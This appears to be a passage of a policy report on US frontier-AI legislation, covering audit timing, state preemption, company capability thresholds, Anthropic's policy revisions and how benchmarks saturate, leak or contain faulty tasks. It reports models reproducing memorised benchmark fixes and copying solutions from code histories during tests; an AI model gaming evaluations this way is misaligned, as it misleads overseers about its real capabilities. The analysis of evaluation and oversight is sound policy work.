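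Suppose a law passed in January 2028 calls for a federal cyber benchmark by 1 January 2029 and adequacy assessments six months later. The benchmark arrives a year late, on 1 January 2030. Larkspur goes on sale on 1 September 2029.

| Date | Fixed date | Agency certification | Fixed date with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2029 | Benchmark not ready | Benchmark not ready | Benchmark not ready |
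| 1 July 2029 | Assessments begin with each assessor's own tests | No assessments | Assessments begin with the fallback standard |
| 1 September 2029 | Larkspur's result depends on its assessor | Larkspur goes on sale unassessed | Assessor applies the fallback to Larkspur |
| 1 January 2030 | Benchmark arrives and assessors start to adopt it | Agency certifies the benchmark | Benchmark arrives and assessors get six months to adopt it |
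| 1 July 2030 | Most assessors use the benchmark | Assessments begin | All assessors use the benchmark |

If audits start on a fixed date, assessors examine Larkspur soon after its release, but for at least six months their findings can't be compared with those on rival models. Some companies might have to repeat the work when the benchmark is ready. A fixed date does keep pressure on the agency, because assessors and developers would both complain about working without a common test.

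Under agency certification, Larkspur is on sale for ten months before anyone has to assess it. The findings would then be easier to defend in court because officials had approved the test. But the table assumes that the agency certifies the benchmark on the day it arrives. An agency that feared criticism for approving a flawed test could keep asking for improvements, and the law would give it no reason to stop.

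The fallback design lets assessments start on time and tells companies in advance how assessors will judge them. The most readily available fallback is the developer's own published threshold. Larkspur's developer promised restrictions for any model that beat the professionals' score of 55, so the assessor would apply that threshold and judge whether the restrictions are strong enough. But a rival with a threshold of 80 could release an equally capable model with no restrictions.

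A lenient fallback would also give developers less reason to want the benchmark finished. Congress could choose a stricter one, such as treating every covered model as over the threshold until the benchmark exists. Developers would then want the benchmark finished quickly, but harmless models would face restrictions because of the government's delay.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension, rather than OpenAI's automatic permission to release, when CAISI fails to evaluate a model on time. An extension could also work for a late benchmark. One six-month extension would have moved the first assessments to 1 January 2030, when the benchmark arrived, and a second missed date would have triggered the fallback.

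Compliance audits need only a fixed date, because they mainly check developers against their own frameworks. For adequacy assessments, a fixed date with a fallback looks like the best of the three options. Models would still get outside review if the benchmark were delayed, and Congress could keep the consequences light until the benchmark is ready. Agency certification makes more sense as a condition for automatic restrictions, where an error would do the most damage.

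### The preemption gap

Delaying audits is riskier if the same law removes the state rules that already apply. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that Congress could displace state AI laws quickly but would need years to build the tests and institutions meant to replace them, leaving developers subject to neither in the meantime. The warning concerned OpenAI's blueprint, but the FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, carries a similar risk because its preemption clause has no delayed start.

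The size of the gap would vary by duty. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, federal reports on new models would be due from the first day. Incident reporting would depend on a system that the Under Secretary would have until 28 December to set up. Large developers would have until July 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If California's law lost its force immediately, developers could go up to a year without any US legal duty to publish or follow a framework. Many would probably keep their existing frameworks, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders from the start, but no US regulator could penalize a company for quietly dropping a commitment in its framework.

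The gap depends partly on how a court reads "new" in the bill's ban on "new substantive obligations". The court might decide that California's existing duties aren't new and can continue, though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's law as a target.

Neither the bill's sponsors nor OpenAI appears to have answered the institute's warning directly, though their proposals contain partial answers. OpenAI's proposal would displace state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". If "in place" means a working system, there would be no gap, but it could also mean a law that Congress has passed and nobody has yet carried out. Anthropic says Congress should leave state laws alone unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the company's own proposals. That condition demands a strong law, but a strong law could still take a year to come into effect.

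Trahan's rewrite, which would leave stricter state laws in force, may go further. Targeted News Service carried her announcement on 19 November that the full text would follow, but Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released it by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Timing also matters, because California's law is clearly more protective than federal duties that haven't started, but it might not be more protective than the same duties a year later.

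An end date for preemption would limit the damage if the federal system never worked. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft combined independent verification organizations (IVOs) with a three-year limit on preemption. On the July 2027 calendar, such a limit would expire in July 2030, only nine months after the first IVO report might arrive. Even three years was too long for 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who signed a letter against the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of them, Utah's Doug Fiefia, said at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act dropped the limit and would restrict states permanently.

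The simplest remedy would be to displace each state duty on the day its federal counterpart begins. California's rules on frameworks would then continue until July 2028, and a state's rules on adequacy assessments could continue until IVOs start work. Companies would follow state rules for longer, which the technology industry would probably resist. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that the aim should be one harmonized national approach. But apart from existing differences between states, companies would have only one set of rules for each duty at any time.

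Those differences may grow before Congress acts. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster than Congress. A federal bill that takes longer to pass could displace more state rules already in effect.

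## Company-defined thresholds as an interim standard

If outside reviews begin before federal benchmarks exist, reviewers will need another standard, and the closest available is the capability thresholds that developers set for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and identifies capability thresholds as an element they share. But the thresholds differ so much that two companies could treat equally dangerous models in opposite ways while each followed its own framework.

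### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use.

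AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's definitions of High capability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. In cyber, it reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

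Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

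The policy has no threshold for cyber, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the company assesses these under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts capabilities into tiers. Anthropic published that framework to meet California's law. The company also sets cyber safeguards by comparing its models with one another. For example, it judged Claude Sonnet 5 much weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A regulator couldn't easily apply this method to a rival company, because nobody has ranked the rival's models against Anthropic's.

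Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" describe in words how a model could help people cause severe harm, or cause it autonomously, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). DeepMind expects the levels to change as it analyses the risks, but its framework gives no details of the analysis. Meta's three levels depend on whether a model can "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

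| Threshold | Ability that counts | Comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Helps novices create known threats | Tools of 2021 | No release until OpenAI has reduced the risk enough |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | None stated | No release until OpenAI has reduced the risk enough |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Helps people with basic training make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None stated | Anthropic's existing "ASL-3" protections |
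| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces scarce specialists in work on new weapons | Best AI models of 2023 | Equal or stronger protections over more uses |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level (cyber) | Gives uplift towards severe harm | A world without generative AI | New safeguards |
| Meta, high | Gives significant uplift but does not uniquely enable a catastrophe | Whether other means exist | No release |
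| Meta, critical | Uniquely enables a catastrophe | Whether other means exist | Development stops |

The same risk label can have different consequences at different companies. OpenAI can sell a model at its High level once it has reduced the risk enough, while Meta would not release a model at its high level. Meta would stop developing a model at its critical level, but OpenAI can continue developing one at its Critical level if it has adequate safeguards.

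The definitions also cover different parts of an attack. A model that helps a novice make a known chemical agent but gives no useful help in spreading it would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns creating a threat, but perhaps not CB-1, which also includes deployment. Some baselines are fixed, such as the tools of 2021, while Meta's threshold becomes harder to reach as the alternatives improve.

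None of these definitions includes a score, so the hypothetical Larkspur could fall on either side of most of them. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is.

### How a law can use them

A law can rely on company thresholds without judging whether they are good. It requires the developer to publish its thresholds, test its models against them, act on the results, and let an auditor check that it has done so. The government can enforce these promises before it has its own benchmark.

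Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act relies on company-defined thresholds. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies "risk thresholds utilized by such developer," assesses its models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Before or at each release, the developer must publish the results of its risk assessments under the framework.

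The bill would require a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A developer that violates its framework would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. To keep the yearly audit independent, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the findings.

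California's SB 53 follows the same approach. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes its requirement for a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects, starting with "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Companies must also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill that companies can be fined for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

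The clause on national standards could later connect company thresholds to a federal benchmark. If CAISI published a benchmark that counted as a national standard, each large developer would have to describe how it approached incorporating the benchmark into its framework. But a developer might satisfy the clause by explaining why it gave the benchmark little weight.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leads to more detailed frameworks. METR's example framework, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation for every model, and sorts each risk into tiers. At least one tier lies above the developer's current models, so the company has to plan its response before it has a dangerous model to sell. METR notes, however, that the code doesn't prescribe how to define the tiers.

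METR's sample cyber tier is much easier to test than the companies' definitions. A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time on cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview has probably reached it, judging by its results on the longest tasks in UK AISI's suite. A developer would need strong protection for the model's weights before building such a model, and identity checks on users of its advanced cyber functions before releasing it. METR offers the tier as an illustration and doesn't claim that these safeguards would be sufficient.

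A law also has to specify which company document it enforces. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own policy and a separate framework written for regulators. OpenAI published its regulatory version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, as the regulatory version does.

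Company policies and legislation can define the same term very differently. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, while the FRONTIER Act's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model could pose a catastrophic risk under the bill and still be far below CB-2. A court would probably enforce the document that a company published to satisfy the law, so the company could weaken its better-known policy without breaching any legal duty.

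### How the thresholds have worked

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. In late 2025 OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cyber capability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 had scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

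Anthropic had done something similar in biology. According to its report on its ASL-3 protections, the company decided to apply them to its next frontier model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before the need was certain and expected to improve them through use.

These decisions put the burden on the company to show that a model is below the threshold. This makes a vague threshold more useful, because the company doesn't have to wait for a score that settles the question. But the companies chose to be cautious, and an auditor who checks only compliance couldn't object if a company waited for firm evidence, unless its framework promised precaution.

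GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a company will apply its strictest label to its own product. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In August it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It rated the model Critical in September, seven months after first treating a model as High. UK AISI, a government laboratory, later ran its own tests on the Zero Energy network, and the results supported the Critical rating.

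Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. At CB-1, the company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now. These include filters that block dangerous conversations, access controls for trusted users, and payments to people who report ways around the filters. At CB-2, the company would extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

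Anthropic has also assessed some models by comparing them with earlier ones. It found that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons save time when a company releases several models a year. But if the company has underestimated the earlier model, it may repeat the error for each model it compares with that one.

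Companies also make mistakes in following their own rules. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. An auditor could easily have confirmed that the tests were late, but would have needed technical expertise to judge whether the missing techniques caused the tests to understate the model's capabilities.

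### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original policy consisted of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge.

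Anthropic argues that one company can't keep the overall risk low by itself. If Anthropic paused while developers with weaker safeguards continued, those developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now mainly a recommendation for the industry.

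*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, which gave it a reason not to declare one. A law that attached heavy duties, enforced by fines, to company-defined thresholds would create the same incentive.

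The pledge had always had an exception in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent ones. The new policy kept Anthropic's existing protections and added a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models the company uses only internally. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors on a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. A revision in April made explicit that Anthropic could also pause in other circumstances.

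Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an open statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

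Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In May it rewrote the CB-2 threshold, which had referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To reach the threshold, a model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist from design to deployment. Anthropic described this as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes to company documents. The new wording looks harder to meet, and it was in force when Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2. The change may not have affected that result, but outsiders would need the detailed test evidence to know.

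The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish a justification, and it wouldn't require the developer to get anyone's approval. Anthropic published its reasons for the February change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that policy had been its legal framework under the bill, Anthropic would probably have complied, unless the change broke a federal minimum requirement.

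A developer could use the same clause to avoid a duty. Larkspur's developer has promised to restrict any model that breaks into more than 55 of 100 test networks. Larkspur breaks into 62. On Monday the company raises its threshold to 70, and on Tuesday it releases the model without restrictions. It publishes an explanation four weeks later, and the auditor finds that the company followed the framework in force on the day of release.

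### Should government set the standard?

In September 2026, a coalition of 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories argue that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow good practice "or even their own commitments", and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

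An audit would address only part of this complaint, because the public would still have no say in the commitments. The companies' thresholds reflect how much risk they are willing to impose on other people, and each company loses sales if it sets them strictly. Anthropic's February rewrite supports the coalition's case particularly well, because Anthropic cited competition as a reason for withdrawing a promise.

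Anthropic and OpenAI largely accept that companies should not set the rules alone. Anthropic writes on its policy page that AI companies "shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe". OpenAI writes in its blueprint for federal law that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. The remaining dispute is over which rules should apply until the government has written its own.

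The argument for using company thresholds in the meantime is that they are the only published ones that developers have applied to a series of frontier models. The federal cyber benchmark is classified, and there is no public federal threshold for CBRN. A new agency that had to write its own thresholds would repeat work the companies have done since 2023, with less experience of which safeguards are practical. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a narrower version of this argument, calling transparency the most "build-ready" part of OpenAI's blueprint and suggesting that Congress start from existing frameworks and reports.

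But the companies have shown only that they can use their thresholds to make decisions, sometimes costly ones, and not that the thresholds separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Astra is a rare case in which an outside body has published supporting evidence. This record justifies holding companies to their promises, but it doesn't justify treating a model as safe because it falls below its developer's threshold.

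The coalition's demand is also compatible with using company thresholds in the interim. In its letter, the coalition asks for a government standard but doesn't specify what should apply until one is ready. If companies had no legal duties during that time, they would have even more freedom to set their own rules. The greater danger is that Congress treats the interim arrangement as sufficient and never pays for a replacement.

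### Four ways to strengthen the interim standard

A federal minimum would limit how weak a framework could be. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would already have to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The regulations must address each subject in section 4, but the bill doesn't say whether they should set capability levels. A maximum cut-off of 60 networks would have stopped Larkspur's developer from moving to 70, but it would require a common test, which does not yet exist.

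The Under Secretary could start with requirements that don't depend on a common test. Every framework might have to cover cyber and each of the four CBRN fields, and specify the attacker assumed for each threshold. It might also have to name the test, score and baseline, and include a tier above the company's current models. Companies would still choose the levels, but they could no longer leave out a field or rely on an undefined word such as "significantly".

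To prevent sudden changes, Congress could require 60 days' notice before a developer weakens a threshold, and keep the old threshold in force for any model already under test. Larkspur would then remain subject to the threshold of 55. Anthropic's current policy commits it to publishing changes on or before the day they take effect, which gives outsiders a record but not necessarily time to object. The rule should exempt changes that make a framework stricter. It would sometimes delay sensible changes, such as Anthropic's move to less frequent but more careful evaluations, and a company could still weaken its threshold after the 60 days.

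A common reporting template would make the differences visible. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the existing commitments, state laws and EU code don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. It recommends specifying which fields a report contains, how detailed they are, how often companies file and who settles disputes over redactions. A regulator would hold the unredacted version.

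The FRONTIER Act contains parts of such a system. Developers would have to publish machine-readable summaries and send unredacted copies to the Under Secretary, who could prescribe report formats. If reports also listed the baseline, the number of test attempts and whether safeguards were on, a reader could see that one company restricts models at 55 networks and another at 80. The comparison might embarrass the second company into changing its threshold, but the company would have no duty to do so.

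An expiry date would keep the interim standard from becoming permanent by default. But if company thresholds lapsed before a benchmark was ready, there would be no standard. Congress could instead have the Under Secretary choose one of the published thresholds on that date and apply it to every developer until a benchmark is ready. The choice would be contentious, but a company that expected it would have a reason to define its threshold clearly and support it with evidence.

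The four measures are compatible but need different amounts of preparation. The template and the notice rule need little new science and could start with the first published frameworks. Minimum levels have to wait for tests that different laboratories can run the same way. The expiry date could vary by field. Company thresholds for cyber could end first because cyber benchmarks are closest to ready. Thresholds for biology would have to last at least until researchers know whether high test scores predict success in the laboratory.

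## How benchmarks go out of date

A federal benchmark that replaced company thresholds would eventually need replacing too. Models may solve nearly every task (saturation) or learn the answers from their training data (leakage). Experts may find errors in the tasks, or attackers may change their methods so that the tasks no longer represent the danger. The best-documented cases are general tests of mathematics and programming, which don't measure dangerous abilities, but a model has also reached the maximum score on one public cyber benchmark.

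### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no model had solved before. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

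Most of the rise in scores came late. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro had set a record of 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026. Epoch AI had meanwhile repaired many faulty problems, which probably explains part of the last jump. Even so, an official who saw the 38% score could easily have expected the test to stay useful for years.

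A nearly perfect score gives little information about ability. In the logistic model that CAISI uses to combine its benchmarks, the information from each task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.023 at 97.6%, so testers would need more than ten times as many tasks at the higher rate to measure ability with the same precision.

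Cyber benchmarks can saturate faster. According to Anthropic, no public test of writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) was hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview when the company released it. Two harder tests followed within about a month. One of them, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), was introduced on 13 May and scores a model by how far it gets, from running a faulty line of code to taking full control of the target. On 3 September, OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 100%. If that figure is right, the benchmark saturated in less than four months.

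In biology, the benchmark closest to going out of date is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which some open-weight models already score about 86%. Harder written tests and laboratory trials leave more room for improvement.

A saturated test can still support a threshold that models have passed. If a duty begins at 50%, a model that scores 100% is clearly above the threshold, and the test can distinguish between weaker models. But the test can't support a higher threshold or show whether a new model is more dangerous than one already on sale.

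### Leakage

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each task, a model gets a description of a fault and the code before programmers fixed it. The model passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the programmers' fixes can end up in a model's training data.

OpenAI tested whether this had happened by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

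OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the instructions never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, enough to move a model across a legal threshold.

Testers can look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on exposed and unexposed tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used in its early tests. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20, the opposite of what a leak would produce. But Epoch AI found that even this 30-point gap was not statistically significant, so the check could easily miss a leak that added ten points.

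Leakage is a particular problem for cyber tests built from known flaws. Epoch AI describes ExploitBench as a set of 41 patched flaws in the part of the Chromium browser that runs web code, all reported in 2024 or later. Newer models may have seen the patches in training, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect score could partly reflect memory. Designers could use only flaws reported after a model's training ended, but models trained at different times would then face different tasks.

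Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, after some models copied solutions from records of past code changes.

### Errors in the tasks

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified also covered the quality of the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 26, the tests checked for features that the task did not specify.

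Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers might score no more than about 84%, even if all its fixes worked. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which might have looked like a slowdown in AI progress. A legal threshold of 85% might never have applied to a model that hadn't seen the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. If that estimate is right, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points, so at least about ten points of the top score came from broken tasks.

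FrontierMath had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

Three engineers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before release, and mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath, but these reviews missed flaws. OpenAI notes that better models make such flaws easier to find, so an agency could expect to discover errors in a test it had considered sound. Corrections might also favour developers, because a company just above a threshold would have good reason to look for faulty tasks that raised its score, while one just below would have little reason to report them.

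### A changed threat

A test can remain difficult and free of errors but become outdated because the danger now comes from something it doesn't measure. ExploitBench covers one component of one browser. In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together, and a test of one agent against one program would not measure how well agents coordinate. In biology, regulators would learn less about the risk from a trial of beginners' lab skills if automated laboratories did the physical work.

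The change can also make a threshold too strict. If defenders used AI to remove most flaws of a certain kind, skill at exploiting them would matter less. The agency couldn't detect either problem from scores alone, so it would also need incident reports and intelligence about attackers.

### How long a test lasts

For tests that measure time horizons (the length of task a model can complete, in human working time), a simple formula gives the useful life. Suppose the hardest tasks are H times longer than models can now manage, and the horizon doubles every d months. After t months the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). It reaches the hardest tasks when that factor equals H, so the test lasts

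t = d × log2(H) months.

With H = 8 and d = 4, the horizon must double three times, which takes 12 months. The table also uses UK AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber, 4.7 and 8 months.

| Hardest tasks, relative to current horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 4 months | 4.7 months | 8 months |
| 8 times as long | 12 months | 14.1 months | 24 months |
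| 64 times as long | 24 months | 28.2 months | 48 months |

A test's life grows slowly with the length of its tasks. If models have a 16-hour horizon, a test with H = 8 needs tasks of 128 hours. Extending its life from 12 to 24 months requires tasks of 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work for an expert. Few agencies could pay enough experts to time such tasks properly.

The formula also tends to overestimate how long a suite will stay useful, because a suite needs many tasks near the top of its range to measure a horizon there. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's software suite take a skilled person 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a suite's longest task took 128 hours but few of its tasks took more than 32, H for a model with a 16-hour horizon would in practice be limited to 2, which gives four months.

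Time spent building a test also shortens its useful life. UK AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy network. If designers chose tasks eight times longer than the current horizon and took five months to build them, only seven of the 12 months would remain.

Harder tests may also lose features that regulators want. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* advises designers of new reasoning tests to give up text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading or the assumption that human experts do better than models. Without easy grading, companies could dispute more of the marks. If experts no longer did better than models, a law could still use the experts' score as a reference point, but not to set a higher threshold.

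### How long a rule takes

Notice-and-comment rulemaking could use up most of a benchmark's life. On an optimistic schedule, an agency might take three months to draft a rule, two to collect comments, four to answer them and one to bring the rule into force. That is ten months, so a benchmark with a 12-month life would have two left.

Real rules can take much longer. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still lacked a key definition after four years. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 4,096-fold in that time. One contested definition isn't typical of rulemaking, but horizons would still grow almost threefold in the 180 days the FRONTIER Act allows for its first regulations.

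### Legal ways to keep a test current

Congress can name the agency that chooses the test and leave the test out of the statute. If it had written SWE-Bench Pro into law in March 2026, it would have had to amend the law by the summer. But when a statute names only the agency, companies can't tell from it what test they will face. The agency is also vulnerable to capture, meaning that the companies it regulates gain too much influence over it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever has the most technical skill can keep influencing an agency that revises its own standards. The most skilled party will often be a developer. The institute recommends published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body.

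An agency can issue guidance faster than a rule because federal law exempts interpretive guidance and policy statements from notice and comment. It could replace a leaked benchmark task within days. But guidance doesn't bind companies, and a developer could go to court if officials treated it as binding. A new administration could also withdraw it quickly. Companies with regular access to officials could influence a draft that the public had no chance to see.

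The FRONTIER Act leaves some room for this approach. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires every regulation to go through rulemaking, but it doesn't describe the Secretary of Commerce's "published methods" for emergency orders as regulations. The Secretary could probably keep these methods current by revising them as guidance. That would also let the Secretary change a method days before using it against a company. Requiring 30 days between publication and use, with an exception for leaked tasks, would limit this.

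Scheduled review gives companies more warning and lets outside groups prepare their own evidence, which offers some protection from capture. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of the rules for safety frameworks. If horizons double every four months, however, they grow eightfold between reviews. Officials can also review a rule and leave it unchanged, perhaps under pressure from industry. Congress could require an extra review whenever the best model scores above 80% on a benchmark or testers find errors in more than 5% of its tasks.

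Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, so it has a strong reason to replace old tests without waiting for a new rule. But it also risks its licence if it departs from its approved plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, so the plan would need to allow for new tests from the start.

The bill doesn't define "obsolete". An IVO that still used ExploitBench could argue that a perfect score remains useful evidence of danger. Revocation is also a drastic remedy when assessors are scarce, because the IVO's clients might be unable to find another. An Under Secretary might tolerate outdated methods rather than leave them without an assessor. The regulations could instead require the IVO to replace the test within 60 days and allow revocation only if it fails to do so.

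Revocation is less predictable for developers than a scheduled review, since they could lose their assessor partway through an assessment. It may also be open to capture, because expert panels would advise on revocations and the clause that creates the panels doesn't require their members to be independent of the industry.

These methods can work together if different parts of the benchmark follow different procedures. The cut-off decides who has legal duties, so changing it justifies a full rulemaking. Replacing a leaked or faulty task doesn't, provided the agency shows that the new version is equally difficult.

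### Keeping a threshold's meaning

A cut-off of 50% represents a different level of capability when the tasks change. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 3% on a newer set of 68 unsolved problems. The same model took both tests, so an agency that moved from one to the other would need a new cut-off.

The agency can revise old results when a benchmark needs small corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two such cases from January 2026. Epoch AI fixed a grading error by re-grading the answers it had saved. When a problem was wrong, it gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%. To do the same, a federal agency would need to save models' answers and keep access to old models after companies had withdrawn them.

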